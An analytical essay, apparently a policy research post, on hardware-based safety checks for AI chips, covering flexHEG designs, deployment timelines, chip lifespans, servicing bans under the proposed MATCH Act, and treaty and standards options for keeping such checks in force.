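Safety hardware might arrive in time, but it would probably stay in force for only a few years. Published estimates of the time from a serious start to wide deployment range from three to twelve years. If work began in January 2027, safety checks on AI chips would be in wide use between 2030 and 2039. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one, chipmaking could have spread too far for such checks to be imposed. The quickest design would then be in force for about two years in the pessimistic case and six in the optimistic one, and the slowest would arrive too late in both.

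These dates apply to AI chips, but many of the machines that Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts would govern run on ordinary controllers, whose supply leading-edge chipmakers never controlled.

### What engineers would have to build

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part design called flexHEG. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and checks everything that goes in or out against a set of rules. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases the secret keys it uses to sign reports, and it can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The owner has to update the firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) about every three months, or the processor stops the AI chip from working.

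The extra circuits would take up little space. Ansari describes a rival design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which shuts down part of the circuitry when its licence expires. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks each block would need more than 40,000 once designers add defences against physical attack.

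Those defences are the hard part, because the device's most likely attacker is its owner. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, sets out a staged approach. Firmware updates to existing chips would come first and give weak protection. Tamper-evident devices, which show permanent marks if someone opens them, would be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Tamper-proof devices, which would make inspections less necessary, would come last.

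Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that run only programs with a valid proof. These chips would need the same physical protection as chips with simpler checks, as well as a supply of proven programs, so estimates for the simpler checks are a minimum for their proposal.

### How long would it take?

CNAS estimates that leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Much of the other technology needed already exists. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Ansari reports that Aarne and colleagues allow four more years for the chips to become widespread enough, so the total is five and a half to eight years.

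*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reaches a similar figure by a different method. It roughly estimates that adding the hardware to all leading AI chip designs would take one to four years. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but some sources put a major change of architecture at about three years. After a new generation goes on sale, the previous one remains useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, though the old chips would still be running elsewhere by then.

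*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an article in a forecasting newsletter, is less optimistic about full tamper-proofing. It interprets the CNAS report as allowing four to eight years for development, subtracts a year for progress since 2024, and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres, for a total of 6 to 12 years. For tamper-evident hardware that technicians add to existing chips, the article estimates three to eight years.

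The similarity of these estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because Aarne co-wrote two of them and the third builds on those two. They also assume money and cooperation from chip companies, which have so far shown little interest in tamper-proofing.

Equipment outside the AI chip could arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a separate secure processor beside the chip would probably be much easier to design than a new AI chip that every country trusted. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which an outside firm might be able to do without much help from the chip's maker. But an attacker can detach an added part more easily than a built-in one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes in and out of a whole cluster. These records would give inspectors evidence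 about declared clusters but would not help them find undeclared ones.

### Prototypes in 2025 and 2026

Progress on flexHEG has been slow. Its developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, and funders gave related projects about $4 million that month. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that no flexHEG project was active by early 2026 and attributes the stall to high costs and little prospect of revenue. Two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were still working on physical protection for AI hardware.

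Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG architecture or the design with scattered security blocks, or tested either against physical attacks. The 2024 demonstration therefore seems to have shown how the mechanism would work, but not whether it would withstand attacks by a determined owner. FlexHEG will almost certainly not be ready for large-scale use by 2027, the target Petrie and Aarne set because companies are building huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may keep using the same hardware afterwards.

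Location checks are much further along. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip, or at least its secret key, is within 1,500 km. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund says working prototypes exist on H100 chips.

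The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require such checks, and called its tracking measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

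*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's timetable from the version that a House committee passed in March. Exported chips would need a basic security mechanism within a year of enactment. Officials would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if they chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks would be compulsory by the end of 2027 and stronger ones perhaps by the end of 2030. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals.

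Senators have been considering whether to add the bill to the annual defence package. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

A location check can reveal smuggling, but not what a chip is computing. The first safeguards to arrive would therefore help enforce export controls but do little to prevent a dangerous training run in an approved data centre.

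### What supports 2032 and 2036?

Ansari presents the two dates as scenarios and shows no calculation behind them, and the paper's evidence doesn't lead to a particular year. Ansari argues that the opportunity is shrinking because chipmaking is spreading, algorithms need less computing power, and developers are learning to train models across distant sites. According to the paper, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way. The assessments it cites of Chinese chipmaking range from approaching parity with recent Western designs to being "years if not decades" from self-sufficiency.

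The pessimistic date also combines two changes, the growth of chipmaking in restricted countries and the progress of distributed training. Only the first creates new sellers of chips. Distributed training would defeat a limit on cluster size, but a check inside every chip could still work even if the chips were a thousand kilometres apart.

Evidence about Chinese manufacturing gives different dates for different aims. A projection from SMIC's record at 28 nm puts competitive Chinese EUV chips at about 2035, close to Ansari's optimistic date. China probably already makes enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A private group might find no seller of unchecked chips until well after 2036, because so few firms make the newest nodes. Ansari's dates are therefore more useful as test cases than as forecasts.

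### Putting the timelines together

The table assumes that leading firms begin serious work in January 2027. The last two columns show how long the safeguard would be widely deployed before the start of 2032 or 2036.

| Estimate | Years needed | Wide deployment | Years in force before 2032 | Years in force before 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS development time plus four years | 5.5–8 | mid-2032 to early 2035 | none | 1–3.5 |
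| Petrie and Aarne, built into the chip | 3.7–7.9 | late 2030 to late 2034 | 0–1.3 | 1.1–5.3 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, tamper-evident, added to existing chips | 3–8 | 2030 to 2035 | 0–2 | 1–6 |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, tamper-proof | 6–12 | 2033 to 2039 | none | 0–3 |

Ansari concludes that a timeline of six to eight years or more leaves almost no margin for delay. The situation is somewhat worse than that, because a safeguard fully deployed just before the leverage ends would soon lose its support. Starting a year later would delay every safeguard by a year and shorten its time in force by a year.

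The table is too pessimistic in one respect. Frontier developers buy the newest chips first, so checks would begin to affect the largest training runs before the hardware was widespread. A government could also use weaker checks while engineers worked on stronger ones.

AI systems might speed up the work. Petrie and colleagues suggest using some to write the software that verifies how people use the chips, and others to look for flaws in it. This would shorten development more than deployment, because fabs would still need months to make each batch of chips and old chips would have to go out of use. Even if development took no time, work that started in 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2032, because these estimates allow three to five years for replacing old chips. Followers could use AI too, which might end the leverage sooner.

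### How long do unchecked chips stay in use?

A chip can fall out of use in frontier research long before it stops working. Epoch AI measures a chip's "frontier lifespan" from its release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. After that, companies can still use the chip to train smaller models or run finished ones.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why owners may scrap chips that still work. Newer chips do more computing per watt, and a data centre has a limited supply of power. Once the difference in efficiency is large enough, the owner earns more by using the power to run a newer chip. A new generation appears every 12 to 18 months, so this pressure builds quickly.

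By 2023 the three largest cloud companies had settled on depreciating their equipment over six years, according to SiliconANGLE, but they did so before the AI boom. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that six years was far too long and estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that the research firm Alpine Macro thought such fears were overstated.

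Later evidence suggests that AI chips have long working lives. Goedecke cites Google's statement that some of its own AI chips were fully in use at eight years old. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Both companies benefit from the belief that chips last, but rental prices also suggest that they do. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago because demand has grown faster than supply. The scarcity of new chips that gives chipmakers leverage also keeps old, unchecked chips worth running.

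A simple model shows how this affects a safeguard. Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip has a check, that every chip lasts L years, and that the computing power sold each year is g times that of the year before. After t years, as long as t is less than L, the share of working computing power without checks is:

unchecked share = (g^(L − t) − 1) / (g^L − 1)

If sales are flat, g is 1 and the share is (L − t) / L. The table uses lives of six and eight years.

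| Years after the rule begins | Sales double yearly, 6-year life | Sales double yearly, 8-year life | Flat sales, 6-year life | Flat sales, 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 50% | 83% | 88% |
| 2 | 24% | 25% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 5% | 6% | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 25% |

How long chips last matters little when sales double every year, because new chips soon outnumber the old, but when sales are flat, the old chips have to wear out first. The computing power supplied by American designers tripled in 2025, so the first two columns are closer to present conditions. But Petrie and Aarne doubt that such growth can continue past 2030, because AI would then need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A rule that began in 2031 might take effect just as the market slowed, and leave a third to a half of all computing power unchecked in 2035.

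Many unchecked chips also stay in use even as their share of computing power falls. If total computing power doubles every year and chips last six years, only 5% of the total is unchecked after four years, but 76% of what was unchecked at the start is still running. American designers had supplied about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If the rule had begun then, about 15 million of them would still have no checks at the end of 2029, enough for 500 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. A government that only wants to supervise the frontier may find 5% acceptable, but one that wants to prevent a particular computation also has to control those 15 million. Each year the rule is delayed doubles the amount of unchecked computing power it starts with.

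*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists several ways to deal with old chips. A firmware update is the easiest but gives the weakest protection. Technicians could add hardware to old chips, starting with those in the largest data centres. Scrapping all of them would be the most secure option but very expensive.

### Why the checks have to last

A training run that is dangerous in 2032 will still be dangerous in 2042, and better algorithms will have made it much cheaper. A rule against it has to stay in force until something else removes the danger, such as a reliable way to make the resulting system safe or a defence against what it could do. Six years could be enough if such a solution comes soon, but it is not enough for the permanent guarantees that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

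Chips already sold would keep enforcing their rules after the leverage ended, and owners would still need regular updates to keep those chips running. But buyers could get new chips without checks, and in a fast-growing market these would take over as quickly as the checked ones had. In the extreme case where sales double yearly and every new chip is unchecked, the checked share would fall by about half in the first year.

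Petrie and colleagues accept that countries able to make chips could leave an agreement gradually by making unchecked ones again. They argue that such countries might choose to stay. In their model, an agreement is stable under roughly these conditions:

- The others would notice a defection early enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race to 75% or less.
- Every country believes that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
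- No country values winning much more than the existing balance of power, with about 1.5 times as the limit.

By a rough calculation, a country at all three limits would be almost indifferent between defecting and keeping to the rules. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero and the existing balance counts as 1, defecting is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. The result depends heavily on the country's beliefs. A country that put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and valued winning at three times the present balance would value defection at about 2.2 and leave as soon as it could make enough chips. Leverage matters most for holding that kind of country to the rules.

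### Ways round the checks

For most developers, the simplest way round a check is to use a chip that doesn't have one. The alternatives are to attack the device or disguise what it is doing. Ansari sorts the likely attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid costs would mostly look for weak points in software and rarely open the hardware. Well-funded private groups could attack individual devices. Governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive even for them. A greater risk is that a government secretly weakens the design or the manufacturing process, which would affect every chip in a production run.

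For this reason Ansari rejects perfect tamper-proofing as the standard. It would be enough to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and to ensure that cheating by governments left evidence. Tamper-evident hardware could therefore come first, which would save years of development, but it works only if rival governments let inspectors into their data centres.

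Some misuse would pass every check. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for security flaws. The chip can't detect whether its owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Devices that never needed the newest chips

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal covers two classes of device, but leverage from leading-edge chipmaking applies to only one of them. AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models, need the newest nodes to be competitive. The controllers that operate motors, valves and sensors in machines, vehicles and laboratories usually don't. A controller may only have to read a few sensors and send a few commands, which a cheap chip made at a mature node can do.

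| Part of the proposal | Chips it needs | Does leading-edge leverage cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that run only programs with a valid proof | Leading edge | Yes, until followers make enough comparable chips |
| Provable contracts in DNA synthesis machines | Usually mature | No |
| Provable contracts in drones and vehicles | Mostly mature, newer if the device runs a large model on board | Only for the on-board AI chip |
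| Meta-contracts, which govern changes to the rules | Same as the device they govern | Same as for that device |

The proof checker itself is short enough to run on a cheap processor, which makes the safeguard easier to build but gives nobody a reason to accept it. Buyers put up with a check on a GPU because comparable GPUs without one are hard to get. A drone manufacturer that doesn't want a check can order an ordinary controller from another supplier.

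The decay argument therefore doesn't apply to most controllers, because there was no leverage to lose. China, which has the most capacity to make these chips, is more likely than the United States to gain leverage over them. FAS's *Taking on the World's Factory* warns that China could build vulnerabilities into the components behind critical infrastructure or even military hardware. A safety controller made in a country its users distrust would raise the same worry.

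Rules for this class would have to rely on control over the finished machine. A regulator could refuse to approve a vehicle without the safeguard, or a government could require it in every DNA synthesis machine sold on its territory. Such laws don't depend on who makes the newest chips, so they could outlast the leverage over GPUs, but they apply only in countries that adopt them.

Existing machines would also take longer to replace. If a type of laboratory machine lasted 20 years and sales were flat, half the machines in use would still have no safeguard ten years after the rule began. Owners could also remove the safeguard by swapping the controller. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem for military drones, where a safety chip might confirm in peacetime that the drone obeys certain limits. They think it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody could replace the chip once a war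 began.

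## What could prolong the leverage or take its place?

Governments could probably prolong the leverage by a few years if they limited chipmaking tools to a few owners and controlled servicing after sale. Neither measure would have much effect on a country that can already make enough chips of its own. An agreement with that country or a standard that buyers want to keep could outlast any chokepoint, but both depend on consent.

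### Keeping chipmaking in few hands

Barnett calls the concentration of the chip supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it, mainly through export controls on chipmaking tools. At a minimum, governments would let the tools spread only to places likely to accept a future verification system.

Concentrated production helps mainly by making chips easier to count. Inspectors who watch the few fabs that make high-end AI chips can record each chip before anyone buys it. Once chips have passed through dealers and smugglers, nobody has complete records. Barnett therefore considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. Inspectors could also count at the few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines. A government could use concentration in this way without withholding any chips.

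Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Barnett rates losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse, probably because a government could still persuade the owner of an untracked fab to admit inspectors, or cut off the fab's supplies. But the fab's machines would keep working in the meantime, its engineers would keep their skills, and the chips it had already made could be anywhere. Better algorithms are rated almost impossible to reverse, presumably because nobody can withdraw an idea once others know it. The two problems also make each other worse, since an efficient algorithm is more dangerous when more unmonitored chips are available to run it.

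Keeping chipmaking concentrated means that toolmakers lose sales and the whole world depends on a few plants that a war or an earthquake could stop. Governments are already paying for new fabs to reduce this risk. These fabs conflict less with hardware enforcement if existing chipmakers build them. A TSMC fab in Arizona, for example, adds a site to inspect but doesn't involve a new company or a government unwilling to cooperate.

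The main objection is that the policy comes too late for China, whose fabs have already stockpiled immersion machines. US officials kept granting licences for sales to SMIC even after listing it in 2020, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Preserving concentration can now only prevent a second or third unwilling chipmaker from emerging. That would still make it harder for a small state or a private group to find a seller of unchecked chips.

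Barnett's test for who may have the tools is also hard to apply, because a fab can run for decades and a government that would welcome inspectors today may be replaced by one that wouldn't. A manufacturing method that didn't need huge fabs would defeat the policy, but Barnett thinks this unlikely in the near term because new processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Barnett would also have governments keep the chips themselves concentrated by limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. The American rule of 19 November 2026 moves in this direction by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempting qualifying buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Big American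 companies will therefore probably own more of the chips in those countries. But the owner of a rented chip can switch it off, which gives foreign governments another reason to want their own supply.

### Servicing, parts and skilled staff

Chipmaking machines need constant servicing after delivery. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* A government that can withdraw this help has leverage over machines that left its territory years ago, including those that make mature chips. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* suggests that limits on maintenance may have a more lasting effect than a ban on new machines.

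The United States already bars its own toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs. In March 2024 it pressed its allies to do the same (TrendForce, *US Reportedly Targets Key Chip Manufacturing Equipment*, 2024), but Dutch and Japanese companies still service these fabs. Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to send spare parts and software updates for restricted machines already in China (AJOT, *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*). The Dutch government can therefore block some servicing case by case.

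A 27 March draft of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would generally prohibit servicing chipmaking machines in China. It defines servicing to include remote troubleshooting, training, process adjustments and the transfer of best practices for maintenance, so it covers know-how as well as parts. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to the allies' machines, on the grounds that they depend on American technology.

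The March draft would also expire after five years. If Congress passed a bill with that clause in December 2026, the controls would lapse in December 2031 unless Congress renewed them. Most estimates have safety hardware arriving later than that, so it would miss much or all of the period in which the law supported it.

Lawmakers have revised the bill since March, and it is still before Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to take up in December (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). On 4 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that he would appeal to Congress directly (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over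 MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

American policy is unsettled in other ways too. A listed company can sometimes order through an affiliate that isn't on the list. A 2025 rule would close this gap, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

### Would a servicing ban stop the machines?

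Some experts think advanced tools in China would stop working within a year of a ban. ChinaTalk doubts the fabs would stop, because most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and live in China, and many work for subcontractors. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left, the fabs could hire these engineers at higher salaries.

Parts would be a bigger problem, because a DUV machine's laser wears out and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk found the bill unclear on whether these firms would have to stop deliveries. The Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply a replacement, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. Chinese etching and deposition tools are good enough to replace many foreign ones, but Chinese lithography machines are not.

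A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate of breakdown. Take the 90 or so immersion machines that Chinese firms bought in 2024, and suppose that a ban puts a fraction d of the surviving ones out of use each year. Suppose also that the Chinese toolmaker Aishengna adds 20 machines a year, its target for 2027. After t years, the number of working machines is:

90 × (1 − d)^t + 20 × t

| ASML machines lost each year | Working machines after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
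|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88 | 98 | 121 |
| 50% | 65 | 71 | 103 |
| 90% | 29 | 60 | 100 |

If machines failed slowly, the ban would hardly reduce the total. If nearly all failed in the first year, Chinese fabs would lose two-thirds of this capacity but recover it within five years. The table is based on generous assumptions about Aishengna's unproven machines. If each did half the work of an ASML machine, the fleet after five years would be equivalent to only 50 to 71 ASML machines. A ban could therefore prolong the leverage by several years if parts are as hard to replace as its supporters hope and the ban doesn't speed up Chinese substitution too much.

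The direct cost would fall mostly on allies. ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China, as Quell reports, and up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Dutch members of parliament have warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

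ChinaTalk cites a similar dispute from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration dropped the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance to the bill, because it threatens particular companies' income rather than a vital national interest. The Dutch response since November suggests that this is optimistic. The Dutch position matters for AI safety because any rule that relies on ASML needs Dutch cooperation for much longer than five years.

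A government could also use servicing as an inducement, offering full support to fabs that build approved safety checks into their AI chips and withdrawing it from fabs that don't. The March draft of the MATCH Act makes no such offer, so a Chinese fab would gain nothing by cooperating. A ban also uses up the leverage, since a fab that has learned to run for three years without ASML has little to fear from another threat. One weakness of the conditional offer is that someone would have to check what the fab was making.

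### Bringing new chipmakers into an agreement

Several proposals would replace denial with a treaty. Ansari summarises one by the researcher Haydn Belfield, which has four linked parts:

- National rules that depend on how much computing power a developer uses.
- An International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.
- A Secure Chips Agreement on the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
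- A partnership on frontier AI between companies and allied governments, under American leadership.

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar agreement for chips would give members access to advanced chips, tools and servicing if they accepted safety checks and plant inspections. Today's leverage would help bring states in, and members might stay after they no longer needed the supplies.

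Barnett thinks the United States and China could form the core of such an arrangement, with each bringing in its allies. It would be harder to negotiate if more countries developed advanced AI or if fewer of them sided with either power. Each new chipmaking state outside the two blocs would also have to sign, which is a reason to negotiate while there are few such states.

### How visible is a chip plant?

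Inspectors would have to find undeclared fabs and check what the declared ones produced. Electricity use could help them verify that a government had closed a fab as promised, a method that Ansari notes Barnett and co-authors discussed in 2025. A working fab runs its machines and air filters day and night, so a large drop in power use would be hard to fake.

Finding a secret fab by its electricity use would be harder. By the earlier estimate, a fab that met Huawei's 2026 target for AI dies would process about 100,000 wafers a year. At an illustrative 2,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer, it would draw about 23 megawatts on average, as plenty of ordinary factories do.

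Purchases would be more revealing, because as long as only a few companies make chipmaking machines, their sales and service records show where most fabs are. Those records will become less useful as China makes more of its own tools, so fabs will get harder to find as the chokepoint weakens. An early agreement could start from a nearly complete list of fabs.

A declared plant could still hide chips by understating its yield, which only its operator knows. Suppose the fab in the example reported a yield of 20% but achieved 22%. With 80 dies per wafer, it could hide 160,000 working dies a year. If each matched an A100, that would be more than enough for the 93,000-chip training run described earlier. To catch this, inspectors would have to watch the tests that separate good chips from bad ones. They could also compare the results with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, which most large AI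 chips need. But yields and defect data are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets, and few companies would want a rival country's inspectors to see them.

Military treaties provide some precedent for such intrusion. Barnett points to the START agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other despite deep distrust. An earlier treaty, signed in 1987, let each side station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah. But missiles are much easier to count at a gate than chips, and neither side had to reveal how it made its missiles.

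If plants proved too hard to monitor, governments could watch the data centres where chips run. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. They were tested under cooperative conditions, and researchers have not systematically tested the method against people trying to disguise their work. Even without disguise, false alarms would be a burden. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs were AI training, and a classifier was right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs, it would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others.

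### Why would a newcomer sign?

A state that has just escaped a chokepoint is hard to bargain with because it has already committed the money for its own fabs. In the earlier made-up example, a country valued foreign chips at $100 billion a year and could make its own for $40 billion. Before it builds any fabs, it should prefer an agreement that costs it less than $40 billion a year. Suppose $30 billion of the $40 billion production cost goes to repay the cost of the fabs, which the country owes whether or not it uses them. Once the fabs exist, making its own chips costs only another $10 billion a year, so it would reject any terms that cost more. Negotiators can therefore demand far more before a country builds its fabs than afterwards, though the country might sign and keep building in secret.

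A country that can make its own chips could still have reasons to join a verification agreement later. It may be independent at one step of chipmaking but depend on foreign suppliers at another, as Aishengna's reliance on Japanese parts shows. It would also belong to a small group of chipmakers and might want to keep it small. Above all, its government might fear AI itself. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today but might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

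Nuclear history suggests that newcomers sometimes join agreements, but on terms that favour them. France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964. Both joined the NPT only in 1992, under a clause that recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. India, which first tested a device in 1974, has never joined. In 2008 it accepted permanent inspections at its civilian reactors in return for foreign fuel and technology, but kept its military reactors outside the deal. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

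A deal like India's would be worth having for AI, though well short of universal enforcement. A new chipmaking country might put checks in every chip it exported but exempt its own military data centres. Private groups and smaller states would then still have trouble buying unchecked chips, but that country's government could train any AI model it liked.

### Standards that outlast their sponsor

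Governments could also use the years of leverage to make safety checks a normal part of every AI chip and hope that buyers keep them. Technical standards can last long after the company that introduced them loses its market power. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and other firms were soon making compatible machines. When IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new design that rivals had to license, a group of them created an alternative. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005, but buyers kept the standard because it ran their software, and descendants of the original design are still widely used.

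Restrictions that buyers don't want have done worse. The film and electronics companies behind the DVD required licensed players to refuse discs sold for other regions. The format succeeded, but players that ignored the region codes, or that owners could easily unlock, soon became common. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but gave the authorities a way to recover the keys. Customers had other ways to encrypt their calls and few bought the chip. The government gave up within a few years. These are only three cases, but in each, buyers valued the features that survived.

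Some safety hardware would appeal to buyers even if no law required it. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt a customer's data while working on it and prove to the customer which software is running. A hospital that rents chips from a cloud company may want that proof, and an AI developer may want it to protect a valuable model from theft. The same circuits could later help a developer show an inspector what it had trained, and this kind of proof could become a lasting standard. A limit on the size of training runs would not appeal to buyers, because it only restricts what they can do. Once buyers had a choice, such limits would probably disappear from new chips unless the law required them, for instance as a condition for approving finished equipment.

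IBM's experience also suggests that a sponsor without market power can't easily change its own standard. Any limit on training would have to fall every year as algorithms improved, and chip owners would have to install each new version. Many might keep using chips that protected their data but refuse an update that reduced what they could do with those chips.
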